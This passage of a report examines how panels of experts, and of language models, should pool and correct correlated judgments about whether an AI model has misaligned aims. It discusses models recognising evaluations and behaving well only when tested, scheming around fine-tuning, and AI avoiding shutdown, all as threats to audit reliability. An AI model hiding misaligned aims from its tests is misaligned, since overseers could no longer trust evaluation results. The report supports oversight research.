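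Broomell and Budescu tested the model on 16 fantasy baseball players, who judged the worth of real players from four or five statistics. It correctly predicted which of four groups would agree most and least, and its predicted correlations were within 0.08 of the observed ones. The test was small and the task was simple. The model also describes correlation between judgments, not correlation between errors, and good judges agree partly because they are right. Broomell and Budescu checked for this and found that accuracy alone required much less agreement than their model predicted.

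They also found that adding a judge usually helps more than adding a clue, unless the new clue is much less correlated with the others. So a second panellist is worth having even when both read the same file, but the benefit of each additional panellist soon becomes small.

### When every expert has the same evidence

In the eighteenth century, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a large enough jury will almost certainly reach the right verdict by majority vote if each juror is right more often than not and the jurors err independently. If each juror is right 70% of the time, the majority of an 11-member jury is right 92% of the time.

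Real jurors all hear the same evidence, which can be misleading. For example, the wind may blow an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, where it would mislead every competent juror at once. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, therefore split the problem into two stages. The evidence points the right way with probability q, where an ideal reader decides which way it points. Each juror then has a better than even chance of agreeing with the ideal reader, and the jurors misread the evidence independently. If M is the probability that a majority agrees with the ideal reader:

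probability of a correct majority = q × M + (1 − q) × (1 − M)

The second part covers the case in which the evidence is misleading but most jurors misread it and so happen to be right. As the jury grows, M approaches 100%, so the expression approaches q. Suppose q is 80% and each juror has a 70% chance of reading the evidence correctly. A single juror is right 62% of the time and a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time, but no jury, however large, can do better than 80%, because adding jurors doesn't make the evidence any less likely to mislead.

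This limits how much a panel's agreement can lower the probability that a model has misaligned aims. Suppose that probability is 10% for Model X before anyone reads the evidence file. A model with such aims would produce a reassuring file 60% of the time, and a model without them 90% of the time. As more experts unanimously answer "no", the probability of misaligned aims falls towards 6.9% (odds of 1/9 × 0.6/0.9) but never below it. If the experts were independent in Condorcet's sense, ten unanimous answers from people who are each right 70% of the time would lower it to about 0.002%. A developer that releases models only when the probability is below 5% could not justify releasing Model X on this file, however many experts read it.

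Dietrich and List's theorem assumes that the experts know nothing beyond the shared file. A panellist who has run separate tests, or has watched the model in everyday use, can raise the panel's accuracy above the limit.

One flaw in the evidence could mislead every expert on a panel. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose a model with misaligned aims misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does, while a model without such aims never misbehaves. An expert who starts with a 10% probability of misaligned aims and sees 50 clean runs should lower it to 0.06% if the model never suspected a test, but only to 8.3% if it suspected one in 96% of the runs. If every panellist overlooked the suspicion, their estimates would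 all be too low by a factor of more than 100.

The 96% does not mean that Mythos 5.2 has anything to hide. A model can consider that it might be in a test without being convinced, and even if it is convinced, it may not change its behaviour. The evaluators here also knew about the suspicion and could allow for it. But if a model recognised a test without revealing this, every expert would read the same misleading file and could not tell that it was misleading.

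### When every expert makes the same assumption

Experts can also share an assumption that none of them questions. Suppose ten panellists all assume that Model X cannot disguise its behaviour in tests, much as Anthropic's argument depends on its models lacking strong covert capabilities. Call this assumption A. Given A, each expert puts the probability of misaligned aims at 1%. But there is a 10% chance that A is false, and if it is, the probability is 30%. The overall probability is a weighted average, as it was for a developer unsure of its own argument:

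P(A) × P(aims if A is true) + P(not A) × P(aims if A is false) = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%

All ten experts' estimates are too low by a factor of almost four, and the spread of their answers doesn't reveal the error. More clean tests might bring the 1% down to zero, but if those tests also depend on A, the overall probability would still be at least 3%. That probability is sensitive to the chance that A is false, rising from 1.3% when the chance is 1% to 9.7% when it is 30%.

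The calculation applies only if the experts took A for granted. If their 1% already allowed for the chance that A is false, raising it to 3.9% would count the same doubt twice. The number alone doesn't show which they did.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of forecasts about AI, shows how much one assumption can matter. Its organisers asked for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of people die within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert answered 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If everyone on a panel assumed slow progress without saying so, the panel would report 2% and might appear to agree.

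### Training, employers and views among AI evaluators

Many of the people qualified to judge Model X have worked together, either for the same employers or with money from the same funders. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, much AI safety research is done either inside AI companies or at nonprofits whose donors often have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as one of its main causes. Coefficient Giving, the largest such funder, has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the outlet discloses. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. A close circle of donors pays for training programmes such as MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors.

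It isn't clear what share of alignment evaluators went through the same few programmes. Co-authorship gives a rough idea of how closely safety researchers work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were within their own field, compared with 68.2% for AI ethics researchers. Safety researchers are not unusually closed by that comparison. The study left out preprints, which many alignment researchers use to publish their work. Co-authors also don't necessarily make the same mistakes, so the 73.5% can't be used as ρ in the formula.

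In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined the field's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They concluded that several overlapping groups had merged into one community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights their account of how heavily this community relies on trust and reputation, and warns that it could become an intellectual monoculture. This descriptive research gives reasons to expect evaluators to share errors but doesn't measure how large those errors are.

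The experts' shared error could go in either direction. A developer's staff may have an interest in finding their model safe. Safety researchers may lean the other way, and a group of researchers quoted in Transformer think this could be happening in the study of scheming. They point out that most of the papers claiming to find scheming were written by a small, overlapping set of authors who have argued that human-level AI may be near. They fear that concerned researchers will read too much into a model's behaviour, as researchers who taught apes sign language did with the apes' behaviour 50 years ago. Drawing half the panel from each group, rather than all of it from one, might make their errors partly cancel.

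Experts' opinions about the field also tend to vary with what they know about it. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding shutdown. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Field describes two clusters of belief, in which experts see AI either as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Asked whether people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, safety researchers averaged 1.3 and academics 2.9 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

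Field suspects that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. The reverse could also be true, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Either way, organisers who require panellists to know the alignment literature will tend to recruit people who see AI as an agent. The survey is weak evidence about safety researchers in particular, since only about ten took part and most came from a single fellowship in Cambridge.

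A survey of attendees at a February 2026 summit on existential risk gives a better idea of what the field's leaders think. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, asked them to read memos by some of its main proponents, and then polled them. The critic guessed that this set of ideas represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. A person who ran the survey accepted the point about selection but thought many attendees had answered before reading the memos.

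The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, so people with a common background can still disagree widely. But nobody answered below 5%, although many AI researchers would. A panel recruited only at this summit would disagree widely and could still include nobody with an estimate that low.

### A mistake that several professions shared

Recruiting from several professions does not guarantee independent errors. In 2025, METR tested whether AI tools made experienced software developers faster. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to reduce completion time by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine learning researchers 38%. In fact, the developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. Even after finishing, they believed AI had reduced their time by about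 20%.

The three groups had different training and reasons for their forecasts, but all got the direction of the effect wrong. Averaging their forecasts would have given a saving of about 34%, further from the truth than the developers' forecast alone. They may all have relied on the same impressive demonstrations, or assumed that a tool that writes code quickly must save time.

METR's later data, discussed in February 2026, suggested that AI did save developers time. But METR did not trust its estimate of the effect, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The original forecasters may therefore have been right about the tools of 2026, though they were wrong about those of early 2025. This single question shows that a varied group can share a large error, but not how often this happens.

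### How feedback and weights can strengthen common error

When Delphi feedback brings estimates together without improving them, it makes the experts' errors more correlated. Suppose the ten experts with a typical error of 20 runs and a correlation of 0.5 see the group's average and each move their estimate halfway towards it. The average doesn't change, so its typical error is still about 15 runs. But the standard deviation of the ten estimates falls from about 14 to 7, and the correlation between their errors rises from 0.5 to about 0.8.

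Discussion can also make the average worse by introducing a new shared error. Suppose a respected panellist argues clearly and confidently that 50 clean audits rule out a lasting aim. The argument is wrong for a model that recognises audits, but colleagues who had their own reasons for estimating 10% or 20% may abandon those reasons and move to 1%. Anonymity keeps the panellist's reputation from swaying them, but they can still be persuaded by the mistaken argument.

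Cooke's performance weights can make a shared error worse if the seed questions come from a period when the shared assumption was true. Suppose eight of ten experts take clean test results at face value, while the other two discount them because a model might recognise the tests. The organisers score everyone on 20 seed questions about older models that rarely recognised tests. The two sceptics prove too pessimistic on those questions, so they earn low calibration scores and may get no weight. If Model X does recognise tests, the weighting has reduced or removed the influence of the only two experts who allowed for that.

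Giving a few experts most of the weight also gives up some of the benefit of averaging. With equally accurate experts, the variance of a weighted average is:

variance = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × sum of the squared weights]

In the example with ten experts, the typical error is about 15 runs with equal weights, 17 if two experts share all the weight, and 20 if one has all of it. Performance weights are worth this added error when the chosen experts are better than the rest. But a good calibration score isn't a sign of independence, since Kallen and Cooke found no significant relation between how dependent a panel's experts were and how well calibrated they were.

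### When agreement reflects knowledge

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* holds that the weight of experts' agreement depends on whether one should have expected them to reach the same conclusion. If their agreement was certain in advance, their shared view is worth only as much as one expert's view. By this test, ten doctors who look at an X-ray of a badly broken leg count as one, because the break is obvious to anyone with their training. Their verdict still deserves a lot of trust, because even one doctor is very reliable about broken legs.

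The effective number of experts therefore measures how much a panel improves on one of its members, not how accurate the panel is. Suppose ten specialists each have a typical error of two runs, and their errors have a correlation of 0.9. They are worth only 1.1 independent specialists, but their average still has a typical error of about two runs. The average of ten independent amateurs, each with a typical error of 20 runs, would have a typical error of more than six. In this case, it would be a mistake to break up a well-informed consensus for the sake of independence.

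Nobody can check how accurate specialists are about misaligned aims, and outsiders often give very different answers. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 brought together specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. After months of debate, the median AI specialist put the probability of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A panel of only specialists would have reported a figure about eight times as high as a panel of only superforecasters, and enlarging either panel would not have closed the gap.

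Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers. On average, specialists gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so both estimates were far too low. Across all the questions with known answers, neither group was clearly more accurate. These results are a reason to take specialists' knowledge of AI seriously, but predicting how fast AI will improve is a different task from judging what a particular model is aiming at.

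Experts and superforecasters now give similar answers on some questions. In the LEAP survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The two groups may agree because both have followed AI closely, or because they read much the same reports.

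Adding an outsider can improve a panel more than adding another specialist, even if the outsider knows less. If five specialists each have a typical error of 20 runs, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average has a typical error of 15.5 runs. Adding a sixth similar specialist lowers that to 15.3. Adding instead an outsider with a typical error of 30, whose errors are independent of the specialists', lowers it to 13.8. With equal weights, the outsider is the better choice unless their typical error is more than about 49, almost two and a half times a specialist's.

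This result depends on the outsider's independence. A newcomer who takes every confession by a model literally would tend to err in the same direction each time, and the calculation doesn't account for such a bias. Outsiders can also pick up the specialists' assumptions, without gaining their expertise, from the same news coverage and product demonstrations. The economists in METR's experiment, who did not write software for a living, overestimated the benefit of AI tools by more than the developers did.

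## Reducing common error and allowing for it in the stated probability

Organisers can reduce common error at several points, beginning with recruitment. They can't remove all of it, so the probability they publish also has to allow for what is left.

### Recruiting from several schools of thought

If all 12 members of a panel come from one school of thought and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 1.8 independent experts. If four come from each of three schools, with a correlation of 0.5 within a school and 0.1 between schools, they are equivalent to about 3.6. The mixed panel is better even if the eight members from the two added schools know less, as long as their typical error is no more than about 1.6 times that of members from the original school.

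Organisers won't know these correlations in advance, but they can avoid drawing too many members from one obvious source. A panel on Model X could draw a third of its members from alignment research, a third from engineers who train models but don't work on safety, and a third from outside the field, such as fraud investigators or forecasters with good records. No more than a few members should share an employer or funder. The organisers should also ask groups that disagree with one another to nominate members, because people in a single network tend to recommend those who share their views.

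Outside forecasters can't replace specialists. Neither superforecasters nor specialists were clearly more accurate overall in the 2022 tournament. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on four measures of AI progress, compared with 24.6% for specialists. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, a larger gain than came from choosing between the groups.

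In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions also had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Seed questions might also fail to show which school is right about Model X, which is a reason to include several schools instead of picking one by its scores. The main drawback is time, since an outsider may need days to learn what a specialist already knows about training and testing.

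### Dividing the evidence before sharing it

Experts who read the whole evidence file together may soon settle on one interpretation. The organisers can delay this by giving one subgroup the behavioural tests, another the findings from inside the network, and another the training records and incident reports from real use. Each expert privately gives a probability and a likelihood ratio for their part of the file. Then everyone reads the whole file and estimates again.

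*Harnessing the wisdom of crowds* (Da and Huang, 2020) provides some evidence for keeping judgments separate. Da and Huang worked with Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings, and restricted what randomly chosen users could see. The consensus was more accurate when forecasts were more independent, and in November 2015 the site switched to a "blind" format, which hides other people's forecasts but not facts about the company. This supports private first estimates more directly than it supports dividing up the evidence.

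Averaging the first estimates does not combine the separate evidence behind them, so the organisers should not treat the average as the panel's answer. If everyone starts at 10% and three subgroups find independent evidence with likelihood ratios of 3, 2 and 2, their estimates average about 20%, but the combined evidence supports 57%.

The experts may also fail to combine what they know when they meet. *Distributed Knowledge in Crowds* (Tausczik and Boons) cites a large body of research showing that small groups tend to focus on information their members already share. An alarming transcript that only four experts have read could therefore get little attention. Each subgroup should write down its main findings before the discussion, and in the second questionnaire every expert should answer a question about each finding.

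Dividing the file means that fewer people check each part at first, so a misreading may go unnoticed for longer. Dividing the file also doesn't correct a flaw that affects every part. If Model X recognised all its tests, each subgroup would still be misled by its own part.

### Listing the assumptions

To bring out shared assumptions, the organisers can ask each expert to complete the sentence "My estimate would be badly wrong if ...". They merge the answers, add suggestions from the challenger who looked for gaps in the evidence file, and ask everyone about the three to five assumptions that matter most. For each one, the expert gives the chance that it is false and the probability of misaligned aims if it is. An expert who would say 2% if every assumption held might answer:

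| Assumption | Chance it is false | Probability of misaligned aims if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Model X did not recognise its audits as tests | 20% | 15% |
| It cannot plan without leaving traces in its written reasoning | 10% | 30% |
| The developer's log of test runs is complete | 5% | 10% |

If at most one assumption fails, the overall probability is 0.65 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.05 × 10%, or 7.8%. (The first two assumptions could easily fail together, in which case the expert needs another estimate for that combination.) The organisers then compare 7.8% with the expert's original answer. An expert who said about 8% had already allowed for these doubts, while one who said 2% had taken the assumptions for granted and should reconsider.

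There is little evidence that such lists improve accuracy. Jackson and colleagues describe a risk assessment framework for AI that requires assessors to document their assumptions, but assessors can still give a documented assumption the wrong probability. The list also can't include an assumption that nobody noticed, which is another reason to have outsiders on the panel.

### What happened when sceptics and worried experts worked together

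In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports the results. Of the 11 sceptics, nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The 11 concerned participants were all specialists, recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

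Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Even this small movement had little to do with the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

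Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups also agreed that powerful AI was probably coming. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%.

The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. Economic effects and most measures of AI progress were weaker cruxes.

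Longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. The groups differed on how soon AI would far surpass people, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of extinction or another severe outcome from AI, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

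The two groups reached these forecasts by reasoning differently. The sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight, and started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because forecasters would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of new evidence. But this reliance on peers also means that an error could spread through a whole group.

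More time might have helped, but other collaborations also suggest that people seldom give up their positions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. About a third reported changing their beliefs, about a quarter reported no change, and the rest gave more complicated answers. Most found the work harder than an ordinary project but thought the result was better. Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so these answers are probably too favourable.

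The most useful thing a panel on Model X could produce would be a good crux, meaning a question whose answer would change the panellists' estimates. Suppose a sceptic puts the probability that the model has misaligned aims at 2% and a worried colleague puts it at 60%. The organisers propose suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested and checking whether it behaves worse.

| | Sceptic | Worried colleague |
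|---|---|---|
| Chance that it behaves worse | 5% | 70% |
| Probability of misaligned aims if it does | 30% | 80% |
| Probability of misaligned aims if it does not | 0.5% | 13% |

If the model behaves no worse, the gap shrinks from 58 percentage points to about 13. If it behaves worse, the two still disagree by 50 points, but both think misaligned aims are much more likely than before. A crux this strong is more plausible when the question is about a model that researchers can test today than when it is about the rest of the century.

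### Correcting for shared information with predictions of others' answers

Another remedy adjusts the average after the experts have answered. Palley and Soll proposed it in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019). Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts the average of everyone else's estimates. The difference between the estimates and the predictions can reveal how far shared information has shifted the group's average.

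Suppose the experts estimate in how many of 100 runs Model X will cheat, and the true number is 10. They have all read the same faulty summary, which points to 40. Each has also run private tests, which point to 10 on average. If they give the summary 60% of the weight and their own tests 40%, their average estimate is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10, or 28. Recruiting more experts of the same kind would not bring the average closer to 10.

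Each expert knows that the others have read the summary but not what their private tests showed. The best guess is that those tests came out near the expert's own estimate, so the average prediction of others' answers is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 28, or 35.2. It lies closer to the shared 40 than the average estimate does. The correction, called pivoting, moves the average the other way:

corrected estimate = average estimate + k × (average estimate − average prediction of others)

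Here the difference is −7.2. Palley and Soll's cautious version uses k = 1, which gives 20.8. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, recommends k = 2, which gives 13.6. The ideal k is 1 ÷ (share of experts with private information × weight they give it). Here that is 2.5, which gives the true value of 10, but organisers rarely know the share or the weight. Rilling proved that, under the model's assumptions and with a large crowd, k = 2 is the highest value that never does worse on average than leaving the estimate alone.

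Rilling compared the methods on data from 12 experiments, with between 46 and 165 judges in each. Typical errors in five of them were:

| Task | Simple average | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories in pictured food | 419 | 399 | 382 |
| Grocery prices | 8.90 | 8.32 | 7.79 |
| Biased coins, each judge saw some private flips | 7.53 | 5.34 | 5.29 |
| Biased coins, informed judges all saw the same extra flips | 9.30 | 8.53 | 8.54 |
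| Winners of late-round basketball games | 0.436 | 0.429 | 0.423 |

With k = 2, the correction beat the simple average in all 12 experiments, and the improvement was statistically significant, by a lenient standard, in 10 of them. One of the two exceptions was the coin task in which the informed judges had all seen the same extra flips, which is the experiment most similar to a panel reading a common file.

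If experts know only what is in the file, they will expect everyone else to give roughly the same answer as they do. The two averages will be the same and the correction will be zero, however wrong the file is. The method can recover private evidence that shared evidence has outweighed, but it can't correct an error when no one on the panel has evidence against it.

Small panels and low probabilities cause further problems. With ten experts, one careless prediction can move the result a lot. In the supplement to their 2019 paper, Palley and Soll report that the cautious correction worked best when a coin's true chance of heads was near 50% and less well near 0% or 100%, where there was less error to remove. If a panel's average is 3% and its members expect the others to say 5%, using k = 2 gives −1%. People also tend to assume that others agree with them, as *A statistical model for aggregating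 judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) notes. This is partly rational, since one's own view is evidence about other people's, but too much of it shrinks the gap between the panel's estimates and its predictions of others' estimates, which the method needs.

A panel on Model X should still ask for these predictions in the first round, before anyone sees the others' answers, because they take each expert only a minute. If there is a large gap, the organisers should look for private evidence that the discussion has not yet covered, but they should not change the published probability because of the gap.

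They also should not pay experts for guessing one another's answers to the target question. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose such rewards for questions that nobody can settle, with each forecaster predicting the median of a separate group. In their experiment, this produced forecasts as accurate as rewards based on the true answers, and both did better than no reward for accuracy. But a forecaster who notices a flaw that others will probably miss earns more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each person has a 10% chance of spotting the flaw, a team of five will miss it 59% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a team of 50.

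### Allowing for the error that remains

McAndrew and colleagues list correlated experts among the major unsolved problems in combining forecasts, so any allowance will be rough. The organisers can start with seed questions that ask for a number of runs out of 100. They square each expert's errors and average them, then do the same for the errors of the panel's average estimate. With n experts:

R = average squared error of the panel's estimate ÷ average squared error of its members

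correlation = (n × R − 1) ÷ (n − 1)

If ten experts have a typical error of 20 runs and their average has a typical error of 15, R is 15² ÷ 20², or 0.56, and the correlation is about 0.5. Unlike the measure Kallen and Cooke used, R also detects when all of a panel's members guess too high every time, because it is then close to 1.

The organisers then apply this correlation to the target question. Suppose the ten experts' log-odds average −3, which corresponds to 4.7%, and have a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of the answers would then lie between 1.8% and 12%. The uncertainty in the average is:

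standard deviation of the average = spread of the answers × √[(correlation + (1 − correlation) ÷ n) ÷ (1 − correlation)]

If the errors follow a bell curve, this gives a 90% range for the probability that someone who interpreted all the obtainable evidence perfectly would state:

| Correlation of errors | 90% range around 4.7% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% to 7.7% |
| 0.3 | 1.5% to 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% to 22% |
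| 0.8 | 0.2% to 58% |

Twenty seeds can't measure the correlation precisely, so the organisers should show the range for several values of it. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) found only modest dependence in how close experts' medians came to the truth, which suggests that the lower rows may be too pessimistic for many panels. It also found that experts' percentage errors have very fat tails, so huge misses are much more common than a bell curve implies, which is a reason to treat any of these ranges as a minimum.

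A decision-maker who needs one figure should average over the range instead of taking its middle. At a correlation of 0.5 this gives about 7%, close to what an equal-weight linear pool of the same answers would give. Extremizing by doubling the log-odds would instead lower the figure to 0.25%, which is below the bottom of the range. The organisers have no reason to extremize when the experts share most of their evidence.

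A correlation measured on seeds can miss an error that appears only on the target. Suppose every expert assumes that models don't recognise their audits, and this is true of all 20 seed models. The measured correlation might then be 0.1, even though all ten experts would be wrong together about a Model X that does recognise its audits. Including model organisms trained to recognise tests would expose this assumption, but the organisers can test only the assumptions they have thought of. They should therefore publish what the probability would be if each main assumption were false, as well as the range based on seeds.

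When experts can't put even a rough probability on an assumption, CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* recommends reporting two numbers, called belief and plausibility. If a die has a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody has seen, the belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one side is known to have one, and the plausibility is 4/6, because four sides could. A panel might report that 5% of its weight rests on evidence that Model X has misaligned aims, 60% on evidence that it doesn't, and 35% on evidence that can't distinguish the two. The belief that the model has misaligned aims would then be 5% and the plausibility 40%. Reporting both is more candid than reporting only the 5%, but a developer that accepts at most a 10% probability of misaligned aims still has to decide what to do about the 35%.

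### What a panel should publish

The Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration is a good model for disclosure. Its report includes the wording of every question, individual forecasts, reasons for changes and examples of the exchanges between participants. The institute also released its code and the participants' forecasts on the cruxes, with aliases in place of names. The report discloses that the project's funder helped recruit the concerned group.

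For Model X, a panel of ten might publish the following summary, with the reasons for each estimate attached:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact question | Misaligned aims that operate in at least 1% of relevant tasks, in at least three of five kinds of work |
| Individual estimates | 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 8%, 15% |
| Pooled results | Median 2%, geometric pool 2.1%, equal-weight linear pool 3.6% |
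| Main shared assumption | Model X did not recognise its audits. Eight experts took this for granted. The panel gives a 15% chance that it is false, and a 25% probability of misaligned aims if so |
| Conflicts of interest | Four experts have worked for the developer. They average 1.1%, and the other six average 5.2% |
| What would change the number | Suppressing the model's sense of being tested. The linear pool would rise to 20% if it then behaved worse, and fall to 1.5% if it did not |

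Suppose the developer has promised to release Model X only if the probability is below 5%. All three pooled results are under that limit, so the developer could truthfully say in a press release that the panel supports releasing the model. Readers of the full summary can check how secure that conclusion is.

The question leaves out aims that appear only under rare conditions, so even a sound 3.6% would not cover them. Two people's estimates account for almost two-thirds of the linear pool, so their reasons deserve a close reading. If the eight people who gave lower estimates all cite the same clean audit, the reader should count their estimates as little more than one opinion.

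The shared assumption matters most. If 3.6% is roughly the panel's answer when the assumption holds, the overall probability is 0.85 × 3.6% + 0.15 × 25%, or about 7%, which is over the limit. The experts with ties to the developer also gave much lower answers than the other six, whose linear pool alone would have been just over 5%. This gap could reflect bias or better knowledge of the model. Publishing each group's average lets readers see the gap without identifying any expert, provided each group has at least three or four members.

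In the last entry, the panel names an experiment that bears directly on whether Model X recognised its audits, and the release depends on the answer. Running this experiment before the release would be more useful than arguing over which pooled result to quote. If the summary left out this entry or the assumptions, readers couldn't tell whether 3.6% was a robust finding or depended on one untested belief.

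## Using language models as panel members

To find out how much the Model X panel's answer depends on one clean audit, the organisers can run a language-model panel once with the audit in the file and once without it, and compare the answers the same day. Human experts can't forget the audit, so the same test would need a second panel that had never seen it, and a three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026, *Scalable Delphi*). With a language model, the organisers can also repeat a run to see how much the answer varies, publish the exact instructions, and run the panel again when new evidence arrives.

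A panel of language models costs far less than a panel of human experts. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's study of nine cybersecurity experts using language models instead, one version took 11 minutes and cost about $11.

### Fifty experts from one model

Barrett and colleagues built an early panel of this kind to supply the probabilities that a safety case needs. It worked as follows:

1. They created 50 "experts" by giving copies of OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist.
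2. Each expert read a description of a possible event and gave a probability. The researchers set the model's randomness high so that the copies would give varied answers.
3. A program calculated the average and the standard deviation of the answers. If the standard deviation was below ten percentage points, the process stopped.
4. Otherwise, every expert saw the group's statistics and the individual answers, then estimated again, for up to five rounds.
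5. The final probability was a weighted average, with more weight for experts whose answers varied less between rounds.

The last step is hard to defend. An expert who answers 20%, 21% and 20% gets 20 times the weight of one who answers 20%, 40% and 40%, even if the second expert changed their answer because of a good argument. Delphi feedback is supposed to encourage this kind of revision.

Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known answers and all posted after the model's training data ended. The model panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus crowd, although the crowd had sometimes seen more than six months of additional news. But good calibration doesn't show that the panel could predict which events would happen. The panel's estimates also tended to differ more on the questions it got wrong, though this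 result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Barrett and colleagues then applied the method to eight doubts about a safety case for cyber misuse. The model gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models might scheme and get around fine-tuning. That doubt was about a type of argument in general, not any particular model's aims. Over ten runs, the standard deviation of each estimate was between four and seven percentage points. Barrett and colleagues count this consistency as a strength, but runs of the same model can all repeat the same mistake. They concluded that the method was reproducible, potentially more transparent than asking people, and worth investigating further. They also concluded that a mixture of people and models would probably do better.

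### Three tests of a model panel

Lorenz and Fritz used newer models, mainly GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and tested them more thoroughly. Their panels usually had five members, all running on the same model but with different personas, such as a malware analyst or a former intelligence officer. Another copy of the model acted as mediator and summarised the answers between rounds.

For the calibration test, the panel estimated how often an AI agent would succeed at a set of hacking tasks, given the results of other agents. On three sets of tasks, the correlation between the estimates and the true success rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about five percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents. The models had probably not memorised the answers, because their errors were about three to four times as large when they were asked to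 recall success rates on one of the sets without seeing the other agents' results.

The panels' task was easier than it looks from the correlations. One set of tasks included finding, exploiting and repairing security flaws. Agents were much better at repairing flaws than at finding them, so guessing the average for each kind of task was enough to get a correlation of 0.79. Within each kind, the panels' correlation averaged about 0.71.

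Lorenz and Fritz next tested whether the estimates improved with more evidence. When they hid the names of the agents and the task sets, the correlations within each kind of task were 0.30, −0.22 and −0.40. With full information, the correlations rose to 0.71, 0.97 and 0.92. Most of the improvement came from revealing the agents' names, so the panels relied heavily on prior knowledge of those systems. A model panel on Model X might likewise base its judgement on the developer's reputation instead of the transcripts, unless the organisers removed the names.

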